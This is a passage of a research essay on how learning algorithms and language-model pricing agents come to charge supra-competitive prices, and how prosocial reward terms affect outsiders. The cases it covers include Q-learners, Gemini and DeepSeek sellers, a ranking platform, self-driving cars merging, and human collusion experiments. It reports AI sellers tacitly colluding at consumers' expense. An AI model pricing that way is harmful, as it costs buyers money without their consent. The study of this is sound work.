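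Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, worked out how this can happen. Their agents keep a single estimate for each action, whatever the other agent did before. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, the process goes roughly as follows:

1. While both agents cooperate, each estimates that cooperating pays about 3.
2. One agent occasionally tries defecting and gets 4. Its estimate for defecting rises until it prefers to defect.
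3. The other agent now gets 0 for cooperating, so it soon defects too, and both get 1.
4. Both agents now defect in almost every round, so their estimates for defecting fall quickly. They rarely try cooperating, so their estimates for that change slowly and stay too high.
5. Cooperating looks better again to both agents at about the same time, and the cycle restarts.

The agents' estimates are wrong in the same way because both agents learned from the same rounds. Neither agent threatens the other. Banchio and Mantegazza call this *spontaneous coupling* and show that it disappears if an algorithm updates its estimates for all actions equally fast, for example by working out what the actions it didn't take would have earned.

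Other researchers have found high prices without threats. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* cites work by Hansen and colleagues in which sellers charged them despite using algorithms that cannot punish. It also cites Asker and colleagues, who found that prices fell to competitive levels once sellers that considered only current profit updated all their estimates together.

Calvano and colleagues also gave settled sellers new partners and let them continue learning. Profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% before partly recovering. They took this as a sign that coordination is almost entirely specific to each pair, but the result doesn't settle the dispute. A seller could earn less with a stranger because the stranger responds to price cuts differently, or because the two sellers' errors no longer match.

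Both explanations can be right for different sellers. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that under some conditions Q-learners keep prices high without any punishment, which it calls "naive collusion", and that under others they respond to a price cut by abandoning the high price. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports punishment that varied much less between runs than in the original experiment. But in some runs, a forced price cut was profitable over the next 100 periods. About a fifth of those runs showed a punishment pattern too weak to deter the cut, and more training didn't strengthen it.

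### Rivals that keep meeting

If spontaneous coupling is the cause, prices should depend on whether the same sellers keep meeting. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment. Four agents in the same market either kept one partner throughout or changed partners at random. Each agent included a small language model, but a Q-learning table set the price.

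Over 40 runs of 8,000 rounds, keeping the same partner raised the average profit gain by 27 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 20 to 35. The effect appeared in all 20 pairs of runs. Random prices would produce a profit gain of 38% in this market, so even a moderately positive gain doesn't show that agents have learned to keep prices high.

In half of the runs, the agents couldn't see their rival's price, so the part of the agent that sets the price couldn't detect a cut and punish it. Agents with a permanent partner still had an average profit gain of 53%, compared with 23% for those whose partners changed, and this gap lasted until the end of training. When agents could see their rival's price, the gap shrank and by the end was no longer clearly different from zero. Arslan and colleagues hadn't preregistered this breakdown, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

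Arslan and colleagues also found that a forced price cut can make ordinary competition look like punishment. In this market, a seller that cares only about the current period should charge 1.65 if its rival charges 1.90, and 1.48 if its rival charges 1.50. It lowers its price after the rival's cut only because a lower price is now more profitable. When agents could see the cut, such responses made up between a third and a half of what the uncorrected test measured as punishment. After subtracting them, the researchers couldn't tell whether permanent partners punish more.

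Customers pay the same whether a high price results from threats or mistakes, but the cause may affect how long the price lasts. In the runs with hidden prices, an agent with a permanent partner could usually have earned more immediately by cutting its price, without its rival reacting. Its owner would gain by switching to an algorithm that learns better. A seller that maximises joint profit has no such gain to make from undercutting its rival, so a better algorithm would bring its price closer to the monopoly level. Prosocial rewards could therefore keep prices high even after better algorithms had eliminated selfish learners' mistakes.

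### Many other algorithms compete

Sellers might use algorithms other than Q-learning. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested seven others in every possible pairing, with ten runs each. The sellers offer identical goods that cost them 0.10 each. Buyers will pay up to 0.36, and the cheaper seller gets all 1,000 sales each period.

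One of the seven, UCB, favours prices whose profit is still uncertain. Two UCB sellers kept their prices near the ceiling. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended in the competitive range, at or just above cost. These included most pairings with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that, like Q-learning, is designed to earn high long-run reward. PPO also moved towards competitive prices in a market where the sellers' products differed, so aiming for long-run profit isn't enough to produce high prices.

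Self-interested sellers can take a long time to reach competitive prices. Pairs of sellers that learned only from their own profits typically needed about 600,000 periods before their prices settled near cost, and some needed several million. If each period were an hour, customers could pay too much for years.

### Language models that set prices

Companies have begun to let language models set prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions Project Vend, in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude set prices in a small real shop. A language model needs no training in the market. It reads instructions and a record of past sales, then replies with a price.

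The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, which Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer first posted in 2024. Two sellers in a market like the one with Q-learners reached prices above the competitive level. Each seller's price followed its rival's previous price in a way the researchers interpreted as reward and punishment. According to Keppo and colleagues, different prompts changed how high prices went, but prices stayed above the competitive level.

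Bichler and colleagues rebuilt this set-up with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and compared it with another way of using the same model. Both versions sold identical goods in the market described above.

| | Full price history | Summarised results |
|---|---|---|
| What the model sees | Both sellers' prices in each of the last 100 periods | A summary of its own results at each price |
| What it decides | One price, every period | A probability for each price, every 25 or 50 periods |
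| Runs | 5, of 300 periods | 10 for each interval, of 2,000 periods |
| Average market price | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Consumers' share of the surplus | 15% | 95% |

Buyers take all 1,000 units at any price up to 0.36, so the whole consumer loss is a transfer to the sellers.

The difference in prices doesn't come from the instructions. The prompt for the high-priced sellers makes the user's long-run profit the "TOP PRIORITY" and contains no instruction to consider their rival's profit. The summary-based sellers that decided every 50 periods had the same goal in their prompt, yet their prices ended up just above cost.

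Bichler and colleagues tested which features mattered by changing them separately and together in the market with differing products, running each version five times. They scored prices on a scale from 0, the selfish single-round price, to 1, the joint-profit price.

| Version | Price score |
|---|---|
| Full history, rival's price visible | 0.97 |
| Probabilities instead of a single price | 1.07 |
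| Summarised history | 0.53 |
| Rival's price hidden | 0.56 |
| Summarised history and rival's price hidden | 0.31 |
| Both, with probabilities every 50 periods | 0.14 |

The information available to the model mattered much more than the form of its answer. The result for hiding the rival's price is uncertain, because individual runs ranged from about 0.25 to 0.93.

The models' notes fit this pattern. Sellers given the full history often wrote about avoiding price wars or how the rival would respond to a price cut, while sellers given summaries wrote mostly about which prices had sold well. Bichler and colleagues are cautious about this evidence because a model's stated reasons may not determine its prices.

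Hiding information doesn't always make sellers compete. In one run, a seller with the full history faced a summary-based seller that couldn't see its rival's price. The seller with the full history kept returning to a high price, and the summary-based seller learned from its own sales that it could charge nearly as much. The market price averaged 0.26 over the last 100 periods.

Selfish instructions also produced very different prices in the same market depending on the model. In an exploratory part of their study, Arslan and colleagues let untrained language models set prices themselves. Two models from the Qwen2.5 family charged more with a permanent partner than with changing ones when the prompt left out the rival's price. Mistral-7B had a profit gain of about 97% and OLMo-2-7B about 84%, whether or not they kept the same partner.

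### Collusion between unlike sellers

Most of these experiments pair a seller with a copy of itself, but competing firms often use different software, data and goals. Keppo and colleagues studied such differences with DeepSeek-R1, an open-source reasoning model, in a repeated price-setting market. They told some sellers (the "patient" ones) to maximise profit over a long horizon and others over a short one. The table shows how far prices ended above the competitive level.

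| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two short-sighted sellers | About 0% |
| One with more price data than the other | 7% |
| A patient language model and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| A patient language model and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
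| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

Different goals, data or algorithms all weakened collusion. A difference in model size didn't, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it. Prices rose most with three sellers, though they took longer to settle. With five sellers, prices were close to the competitive level. By contrast, four identical Gemini sellers tested by Bichler and colleagues ended at the price ceiling, though that was a single run in a different market.

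Evidence from real markets also suggests that similarity matters. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, who found that algorithmic pricing raised margins only when all local competitors had adopted it.

A seller can also gain by using different software from its rivals. Bichler and colleagues had their summary-based seller, which decided every 25 periods, compete against standard learning algorithms. It earned 71–72% of the market's profit over 2,000 periods, mostly by undercutting rivals that were still learning, and consumers kept 72–84% of the surplus towards the end. The chance to earn more than a slow rival can therefore push prices down, at least while sellers choose their software independently.

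### A platform that profits from bad recommendations

Most pricing experiments report prices or profits, so readers have to infer what buyers lost. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) measures consumer surplus directly, as the quality of the product bought minus its price. The simulated market has six sellers, an online platform and an AI shopping agent that buys for the consumer. The agent is a formula rather than a live language model, but it has biases that other researchers have measured in language models, such as a strong preference for products at the top of a list.

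The platform decides how much sellers' payments count in its ranking and which products get a badge. Sellers decide how much to pay for a good position and how much to tailor their descriptions to the shopping agent. Sellers don't set prices, so consumers lose by getting worse products for their money. The platform and the sellers use Q-learning, and each learns only from its own profit. The table gives averages over 100 trials, compared with a baseline in which the platform ranks by quality and sellers don't manipulate their descriptions.

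| Who learns | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.303 | – |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

The sellers' learning helps consumers if the platform ranks by quality. Better products have higher margins in this model, so their sellers can spend more on descriptions, and the shopping agent picks good products more often. If the platform learns to favour sellers that pay, the seller of a poor product can buy the top position and use the product's description to turn that position into sales. The worst seller's share of purchases rises from 5.5% to 18.6%.

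When Affonso fixed in advance how much weight the platform's ranking gave to payments, the sellers' learning still helped consumers at a weight of two thirds. It harmed them when the platform ranked by payments alone.

The loss depends on how biased the shopping agent is, and it disappears if the agent has no biases. It is also measured against a generous baseline, ranking purely by quality, which a platform that profits from selling positions may never use. Even so, consumers lost over a third of their surplus to a platform and sellers that had no concern for each other and no agreement between them.

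### Where a prosocial term would add most harm

In the market with two differing products, if a designer gives both sellers a shared reward (λ = 1) and they learn to maximise their joint profit, consumer surplus is 32.7. The extra loss to consumers depends on what the same sellers would have done without the shared reward. The language-model figures are from Bichler and colleagues, and the Q-learner figure is calculated above.

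| Selfish sellers | Consumer surplus without the term | Extra loss from the term |
|---|---|---|
| Single-round competition | 71.5 | 38.8 |
| Language models with summarised results | 66.1 | 33.4 |
| Q-learners | 45.2 | 12.5 |
| Language models with full price history | 33.7 | 1.0 |

The shared reward costs consumers more than half of their surplus if the sellers would otherwise have competed, but almost nothing if the sellers are language models that see every price. Both are upper estimates, because agents often learn badly from a shared reward. A designer would have to run the same agents in the same market with and without the shared reward to measure its actual effect.

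The comparison also depends on who could add such a term. The most likely candidate is a company that supplies pricing software to every seller. It might also give them all the same model and data, and agents that similar have often reached high prices without such a term. Adding the term would then do little extra harm, unless the company's setup would otherwise have led the agents to compete, as the summary-based sellers did.

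## Experiments that change whom the reward covers

To learn how a prosocial term affects outsiders, a researcher can train the same agents several times and change only whose payoffs the term covers. The closest published test uses self-driving cars. In *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) gave each car a reward with separate parts for its own driving, for other autonomous cars and for human drivers. They compared cars trained on all three parts with cars trained on fewer.

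### Letting a car merge

In the simulated task, a car on a ramp has to join a highway where autonomous and human-driven cars are travelling close together. One car can't make enough room by itself, so an autonomous car has to slow down and hold back the traffic behind it while the autonomous cars ahead speed up to open a gap.

Each autonomous car's reward is

reward = w₁ × own driving + w₂ × driving of other autonomous cars + w₃ × (human drivers' speed + merge bonus)

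"Own driving" combines measures such as distance, speed and smoothness. The other two parts are sums over the vehicles the car can perceive, and a human driver's speed counts for less the further away the driver is. The merge bonus is 1 once a human driver on the ramp has joined the highway. If w₃ is zero, the autonomous cars are insiders and the human drivers are outsiders.

Toghi and colleagues planned to test four rewards for autonomous cars: own driving only, own driving plus other autonomous cars, own driving plus humans, and all three. They planned to test each with an autonomous merging car and with a human-driven one. They never ran the version that adds only humans, because they thought they could infer its results by comparing cars rewarded for all three with cars rewarded for own driving plus other autonomous cars. That works only if concern for humans has the same effect whether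 or not the autonomous cars are also concerned for each other. But they also describe the cars' concern for each other as what enables their concern for humans.

The researchers trained the cars for 15,000 episodes and tested them in 3,000 new episodes, with starting positions drawn from a range four times as wide.

| Whose payoffs count | Autonomous car merging | Human driver merging |
|---|---|---|
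| The car's own | Fails in more than half of attempts | Fails in most attempts |
| Its own and other autonomous cars' | Succeeds almost every time | Fails in most attempts |
| Its own, other autonomous cars' and humans' | Slightly safer still | Succeeds in most attempts |

A companion paper, *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021), repeated the comparison using a different network and a mix of four autonomous cars and 20 human-driven ones. When all four autonomous cars had the full reward, the human failed to merge in 12.2% of test episodes. When only one had it, the human failed in 74.4%, and vehicles travelled 269 metres on average instead of 334. Nearly all of these failures were crashes, because a car that can't merge hits the barrier at the end of the ramp.

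### Was narrow concern worse than selfishness?

Cars that cared only about each other treated the human driver much worse than they treated one of their own. But neither paper claims that the human did worse with these cars than with selfish ones, which is what it would take to show that the cars' concern for each other harmed the human. The human failed in most episodes with both kinds of car, and the researchers discuss the two cases together. They predicted only that cars with the full reward would do better than either kind.

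A car that brakes to let someone in also delays the cars behind it. A selfish car considers only its own delay, while a car that cares about other autonomous cars considers theirs too, so there is some reason to expect it to be even less willing to brake. But selfish cars let the human in so rarely that the rate could hardly have been lower. A better test would use lighter traffic, in which selfish cars let the human in about half the time.

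The experiment also changed more than whom the reward covered. The bonus for a successful human merge was in the human part of the reward, so cars without that part had no direct reward for completing the task. In the companion paper, the researchers say the bonus had about ten times the impact of the other rewards and dominated the training. Much of the improvement may therefore come from rewarding the cars for this manoeuvre rather than for how human drivers fare in general.

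The autonomous merging car gives some evidence against that explanation. In the first paper's formula, no car gets a bonus when an autonomous car merges, yet cars whose rewards included each other's driving rewards let it in almost every time. Counting the merging car's ordinary driving reward seems to have been enough. Neither paper tests counting a human driver's speed separately from the bonus, so it is unknown whether that would also be enough.

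The companion paper uses the weighted-sum version of social value orientation, with a second angle that divides concern between the two groups:

reward = cos φ × own + sin φ × (sin θ × autonomous cars + cos θ × humans)

At θ = 90°, only autonomous cars count. At 45°, humans and autonomous cars count equally, but including humans this way lowers the weight on autonomous cars by 29%.

The human drivers were simulated too. One standard equation set their speed from the gap to the vehicle ahead, and another determined when they changed lanes. Toghi and colleagues call this model conservative, and a cautious driver depends more on others to make room. They repeated the test with an autonomous merging car, which takes more risks, and it still failed in more than a third of episodes when the others were selfish. But this test changed both how the merging car drove and whether it was an outsider,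 so it can't show how much each mattered.

Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022) added aggressive drivers and a highway exit in *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*. They compared selfish autonomous cars with ones whose reward covers everyone. They did not include cars whose reward covers only the autonomous cars, so the paper lacks the comparison that matters most here.

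### When helping one driver delays the rest

A car can put too much weight on the merging driver. Toghi and colleagues found that a car with a very high weight on humans slows down and blocks the traffic behind it until the merge is complete. A car with a lower weight brakes briefly, then speeds up and passes the merging driver. Both let the human in, but the first gives up more of its own progress. The vehicles as a group did best with weights between selfishness and full altruism. The researchers also suggest that a very altruistic car may fail to learn basic driving skills.

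In the companion paper, they chose φ by minimising the average of the crash rate and the failed-merge rate. At that setting, both human-driven and autonomous vehicles travelled further than they did among selfish cars, so the drivers who had to slow down for the merge were not worse off overall, at least on average. They also took the human's outcome into account when tuning φ, whereas McKee and colleagues tuned their social value orientation agents for the agents' collective return.

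Average results can hide harm to some outsiders. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (2025) trained autonomous cars to choose routes under several group objectives and measured human travel times between each starting point and destination. Under every objective, some human drivers lost time, while others were unaffected or gained. This happened even with altruistic cars, which spread out onto less attractive routes and drew some human drivers onto a different road. The harm was most obvious when the cars' only goal was to slow humans down.

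### Self, team or everyone

In the merging task, extending the reward to more people helped. In a game with different side effects, a narrower reward can be better for everyone. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, divide each agent's reward into three parts:

reward = ψ × own payoff + φ × team's mean payoff + ω × everyone's mean payoff

The three weights add up to 1. If ω is zero, the other teams are outsiders.

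Radke and colleagues tested 21 combinations of weights in Cleanup, the game in which somebody has to clean the river before apples can grow. They used six agents in three teams of two and repeated each experiment eight times. The table shows how much an apple adds to an agent's reward, depending on who eats it, and the mean reward per agent per episode.

| Weights: self, team, everyone | Own apple | Teammate's apple | Another team's apple | Mean reward |
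|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 230.3 |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 305.5 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 249.8 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 299.4 |

Completely selfish agents did worst, but agents that fully shared their rewards earned much less than agents that kept a small part for themselves. The best combination, in the second row, is equivalent to a weight on the other agents (λ) of 0.4. It earned 33% more than full sharing, where λ is 1.

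The difference came from how the agents divided the work. In a typical run with full sharing, four agents cleaned and two picked apples. The cleaners got a sixth of every apple the pickers ate, which was enough to keep them cleaning. An apple they picked themselves was worth no more to them than anyone else's. When a small part of the reward was selfish, an agent's own apple was worth twice as much to it as under full sharing. Two agents then cleaned and four picked, which produced far more apples. Radke and colleagues suspect that agents find it harder to learn which of their actions led to reward as more of them share it.

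The cleanest test in this experiment of changing whom the reward covers was to replace the mean reward of all six agents with the mean of each agent's two-agent team. This removed four agents from each agent's reward, yet the mean reward of all six rose by at least 30%. An agent that cleans the river for its teammate also helps apples grow for the other teams, so the excluded agents still benefited. Better learning probably explains part of the gain, because the smaller group also made an agent's own apple worth half a point to it instead of a sixth.

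The outsiders could even do better than the insiders. In a typical run with the weights in the last row, two teams each had one cleaner and one picker, while both members of the third team picked. Each picker collected about 600 apples, so the third team got about 1,200 and the other two about 600 each. The third team benefited from cleaning that other agents did for their own teammates, which made it more like a seller outside a cartel than one of the cartel's customers.

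Radke and colleagues also report high equality in the best groups, and perfect equality under full sharing. They calculated equality from the shaped rewards, which are equal by definition under full sharing. If two of six agents split all the apples equally and the others eat none, equality in apples is only 0.33 on the same scale. If four agents split them equally, it is 0.67. Whether full sharing is fair therefore depends on whether the agents hand over apples or the designer only adds the apples' value to other agents' rewards.

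Their results in the prisoner's dilemma were more surprising. They put 25 agents into five teams and paired them for single rounds in which each agent knew only the other's team. Cooperating cost 1 and gave the other agent 5. An agent that counted only its team's payoffs gained nothing by cooperating with another team, but almost all such agents learned to cooperate anyway. The researchers suggest that success with teammates strongly encouraged the agents to cooperate. The reward still favoured defecting against other teams, so better learners might have stopped cooperating with them.

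### Learners that count a rival's profit

Fewer experiments include a rival's profit in the reward. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has one in which two oil refineries bid for pollution permits in five rounds. The bidders use Q-learning, and the versions differ only in the reward, which is a bidder's own profit (λ = 0), the joint profit (λ = 1) or the bidder's own profit minus its rival's (λ = −1).

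| Bidders | Combined profit over five rounds |
|---|---|
| Simple greedy bids | $8.4 million |
| Q-learners with λ = 0 | About $18 million |
| Q-learners with λ = 1 | $19.49 million |

With λ at 1, the average permit price fell to zero. The outsider is the permit seller, often a government, which then receives nothing. But selfish learning had already brought the bidders nearly nine-tenths of the extra profit. Similarly, selfish Q-learners in the pricing experiments charged high prices on their own, although here the agents that cared about each other were buyers instead of sellers.

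In *Beyond Human Intervention*, Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) use the same market as Calvano and colleagues to train a neural-network newcomer against an incumbent seller that has finished learning and follows a fixed pricing strategy. In one version, the newcomer tries to exploit the incumbent. In the other, its reward also gives weight to the incumbent's market share, which they describe as maximising both sellers' profits. The newcomer quickly settled on a stable strategy in both versions.

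The second version is a kind of prosocial reward, but market share is a poor substitute for profit, since an incumbent that sold many units at cost would have a large share and earn nothing. Only the newcomer's reward includes the market-share term. Grondin and colleagues did not try a range of weights or measure consumer surplus, so their experiment shows that such a term is easy to add but not how much it costs customers.

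Other researchers have measured consumer surplus, but with selfish sellers. *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports it alongside profit for two Q-learners with different costs. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) compares Q-learners with full competition and full collusion. When buyers had no search costs, the algorithms raised prices about 60% of the way from the competitive level to the collusive one. When search costs were high, they charged less than sellers would under full competition, and buyers gained. This is probably because the algorithms bid less aggressively for advertising, which left sellers with lower costs to pass on.

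### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to vary λ among learning sellers and measure what happens to consumer surplus. It wouldn't be hard to run. The market from Calvano and colleagues is a natural choice, because researchers already know how selfish sellers behave in it. Consumer surplus per potential buyer follows directly from the prices, using a formula in *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (2022):

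surplus = m × ln(e^(a₀/m) + Σⱼ e^((aⱼ − pⱼ)/m))

Here, aⱼ is the quality of product j, pⱼ is its price, a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing, and m measures how different the products seem to buyers. The experiment would need at least these versions, with the same algorithm, starting values and information in each:

| Version | Added to each seller's own profit | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Nothing | Shows what customers would pay anyway |
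| Concern | λ × each rival's profit, with λ at 0.25, 0.5 and 1 | Measures the effect of concern |
| Hostility | The same term, with λ at −0.25 | Tests whether the effect reverses |
| Placebo | Profit of a seller in a separate copy of the market | Measures the effect of a noisier reward |
| Wider boundary | Rivals' profits and consumer surplus | Tests whether counting customers removes the harm |

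The placebo matters because a rival's profit is a noisy signal that could change what the seller learns, and therefore its prices, even if the seller can't help its rival. The wider boundary is like adding human drivers to the cars' reward, but without a special bonus for one outcome.

For 100 potential buyers per period, single-round theory predicts that consumer surplus falls from 79.4 at λ = −0.25 to 61.3 at 0.25 and 32.7 at 1. With learning sellers, surplus could be higher or lower than predicted, so the experiment should include at least one type of learner that competes when selfish, such as the PPO learners that Bichler and colleagues tested. If selfish sellers already charged high prices, raising λ could do little further harm to buyers, just as the merging driver was already stuck when the cars were selfish.

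The researchers would also have to measure consumer surplus throughout training, since selfish sellers can take hundreds of thousands of periods to reach competitive prices. They could force one seller to cut its price once prices had settled, and compare its rival's reaction with the best reply for a seller with the same λ. This would help show whether the sellers' concern for each other raises prices by itself or by supporting a threat to punish price cuts. Repeating the experiment in the market with advertising would test whether this concern can help customers.

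If consumer surplus fell steadily as λ rose, that would support the view that sellers' concern for each other works like a cartel. But customers might fare worst at a value of λ below 1. If sellers found fully shared rewards (λ = 1) as hard to learn from as the agents in Cleanup did, sellers with partial concern could charge more than those rewarded for joint profit. This is less likely with two sellers than with six, because each of two sellers has a larger effect on the shared reward.

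## Does concern for partners spread to outsiders?

A reward formula includes only the payoffs its designer lists. If a seller's reward gives a weight of 0.5 to its rival's profit but doesn't include buyers' losses, the weight on those losses stays at zero however long training lasts. People don't work from such a list, so someone who treats a business partner well may also hesitate to harm a stranger, or may harm the stranger more readily for the partner's sake. Language models learned from what people write, so concern for a partner could also spread to outsiders in these models, or reduce their concern for outsiders.

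Concern for partners wouldn't have to spread fully to customers to protect them. With two sellers in the running example, any weight λ on the rival raises the price, but a weight of λ/2 on consumer surplus cancels the increase.

### A prisoner's dilemma with a bystander

Christoph Engel and Lilia Zhurakhovska ran an experiment in Bonn in February 2014, which Zhurakhovska (2014) describes in *Impartial Decision Makers and other Third Parties in Moral and Social Dilemmas*. Two participants played one round of a prisoner's dilemma. In three of the four versions, a third participant made no decision but lost an amount h if either player cooperated. Each cell gives the payoffs in euros for the row player, the other player and the bystander.

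| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 5, 5, −h | 0, 10, −h |
| **Defect** | 10, 0, −h | 2.45, 2.45, 0 |

The harm h was 0.30, 2.10 or 4.80 in three versions, and the fourth version had no bystander. In all, 258 people took part, 70 of them as bystanders.

The game imitates two sellers who can hold a collusive price or start a price war. If only one undercuts, it does so by a tiny amount, so buyers still pay nearly the full collusive price. The instructions never mentioned a market, because participants know that price-fixing is illegal and might have avoided it for that reason alone.

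Players cooperated less when cooperation harmed the bystander, and the drop grew with the harm. The researchers also paid players up to €2 for accurately guessing how many others in their session would cooperate. The result held after the researchers controlled for these guesses, so players' expectations that their partner would defect don't fully explain it.

In this version, the bystander avoided harm only if both players defected. In a later stage, the harm occurred only if both cooperated, so either player could prevent it by defecting. In that stage, even the 30-cent harm reduced cooperation significantly.

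Concern for the total payoff can't explain this. Two players earn €10 together if they cooperate and €4.90 if they defect. Even at the highest level of harm to the bystander, cooperation leaves the three participants €0.30 better off in total. At the lowest level, a pair that defects gives up €5.10 to save the bystander €0.30. In the running example, the sellers gain 225 from cooperating and the buyers lose 787.50, so people who spare the bystander would have much more reason to spare the buyers.

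*Conditional Cooperation With Negative Externalities* (Engel and Zhurakhovska, 2012, revised 2014) attributes the effect to guilt aversion, a dislike of letting someone down. The guilt term in the reward formulas instead penalises earning more than others. Engel and Zhurakhovska rule out inequity aversion as an explanation. *Gender and Cooperation in the Presence of Negative Externalities* (2022) also links the effect to guilt aversion. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation could harm a third person, the harm mainly reduced cooperation among guilt-averse women. Men and women cooperated equally often when nobody else was affected.

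In these games, defecting to spare the bystander costs the pair money, but each player earns more by defecting, whatever the partner does. A player who just wants the €10 can therefore defect and feel decent about it, and greater harm to the bystander makes a better excuse. To test whether people will spare an outsider at their own expense, an experiment has to make cooperation pay more than defection for the individual as well as the pair.

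### Colluders who get used to it

In *Conspiracy against the Public*, Johnsen and Kvaløy (2018) had 120 students in Stavanger play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each round, there was a 75% chance that the game would continue with the same partner. When a game ended, players got new partners, which happened an average of 34 times per session.

Each player earned 40 units if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 50 and left the partner with 12. In half of the design, each player who defected also sent 25 units, about 33 euro cents, to the university's student organisation. In that half, two players who cooperated earned 30 units more between them than if both had defected, but the organisation received 50 less, so their cooperation was collusion at the public's expense.

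A selfish player could still want to collude. Cheating gains 10 once but loses 15 in every later round if the partner then defects for good, so colluding is better than cheating when the chance of another round is above 40%, and here that chance is 75%.

| Share of choices to cooperate | No effect on others | At the public's expense |
|---|---|---|
| First round with the first partner | 55% | 35% |
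| All rounds with the first partner | 44% | 23% |
| First rounds with all partners | 49% | 57% |
| All rounds with all partners | 37% | 48% |

At first, the harm to the public deterred people from cooperating, much as it had in Bonn. With experience, the difference reversed, and players whose cooperation harmed the public seemed to cooperate more than players whose cooperation harmed nobody.

The evidence for the reversal is weak. The 11-point gap in the last row is significant only at the 10% level, and even that may overstate the evidence, because the statistical test treats each student's choices as independent although the 20 students in a session kept playing each other. Johnsen and Kvaløy are more cautious in the published version, *Conspiracy against the public* (2021), where they write that the harm tends to increase collusion and that experienced players cooperate at least as much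 with the harm as without it. Even if only the second claim holds, experienced players no longer showed the initial restraint.

Their explanation comes from a theory by Ulrike Malmendier and Klaus Schmidt, in which people put more weight on a partner's payoff when the partner treats them better than expected. A player who knows that collusion hurts the public expects the partner to defect, so if the partner colludes anyway, the surprise creates a bond.

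Concern for the public discourages collusion at first, but a growing bond between the partners can outweigh it. Against a cooperating partner, a player who gives the partner's payoff a weight of λ gets 40 + 40λ from cooperating and 50 + 12λ from defecting, so cooperating is better in a single round if λ is above 0.36. If the player also gives the public's gain a weight of one half, defecting is worth another 12.5, and λ has to be above 0.80.

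The five largest producers of lysine, an animal-feed additive, formed a cartel that doubled its world price. One member described the result on tape: "Our competitors are our friends. Our customers are the enemy."

### Where the human experiments conflict

Several other experiments with outsiders have had mixed results. Zhurakhovska describes an earlier experiment by Engel and Bettina Rockenbach, in which four insiders repeatedly paid into a common pool while three outsiders looked on. Insiders didn't contribute less when their contributions made the outsiders worse off. They behaved as if they wanted to widen the gap between themselves and the outsiders.

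James Bland and Nikos Nikiforakis studied coordination games, in which players want to match each other's choices and can do so in more than one way. According to Johnsen and Kvaløy, players in a single round would pay something to avoid a large harm to a third party, but ignored the harm when their own incentives favored the harmful choice strongly enough.

Klaus Abbink studied bribery and found that the bond between briber and official outweighed fairness towards the workers whom the bribes hurt. Malmendier and Schmidt found that a gift influenced the recipient's decisions more when returning the favour hurt a third party.

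These results mostly agree that people give strangers some weight in first encounters and will sometimes pay to do so. The results differ on whether that weight survives repeated dealings, but repetition isn't the only difference between the experiments. The bystander in Bonn was a person taking part in the same experiment, whereas the public in Stavanger was an organisation to which every player belonged and for which each payment was tiny. A pricing algorithm's customers are more like the public in Stavanger, and the algorithm may meet the same rivals thousands of times a day.

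People also differ in whether harm to outsiders changes what they do. *Parochial cooperation in nested intergroup dilemmas is reduced when it harms out-groups* reports three experiments in which people could help everyone or only their own group. Most preferred to help their own group. Those with a prosocial value orientation did so only if it didn't hurt the other group, while individualists did so either way. The researchers found no sign that people wanted to widen the gap between the groups, contrary to Engel and Rockenbach's reading.

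Social value orientation rewards are named after this psychological trait. In people, the trait comes with restraint towards the other group. The reward formulas include the weight the trait gives to a partner's payoff, but nothing in them produces the restraint.

### GPT-4o is kinder to its partner than people are

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) measured how OpenAI's GPT-4o treats a partner in three short two-player games: a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first one's choice, a game about trusting someone with money, and a game about splitting a sum. As first mover in the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time, compared with 30% for 112 people in an earlier study. When it moved second and its partner had cooperated, it cooperated 98% of the time, compared with 31% for people.

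To summarise the choices, the researchers fitted a utility function with three weights:

utility = (1 − κ) × own payoff against the expected opponent
 + κ × own payoff if the opponent used the same strategy
 − α × amount by which the agent is behind
 − β × amount by which the agent is ahead

All four amounts are averages over the ways the game could go. The envy and guilt terms come from Fehr and Schmidt. The κ term is new here and is based on what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The researchers call it Kantian, after Kant's rule that people should act only in ways they could want everyone to act.

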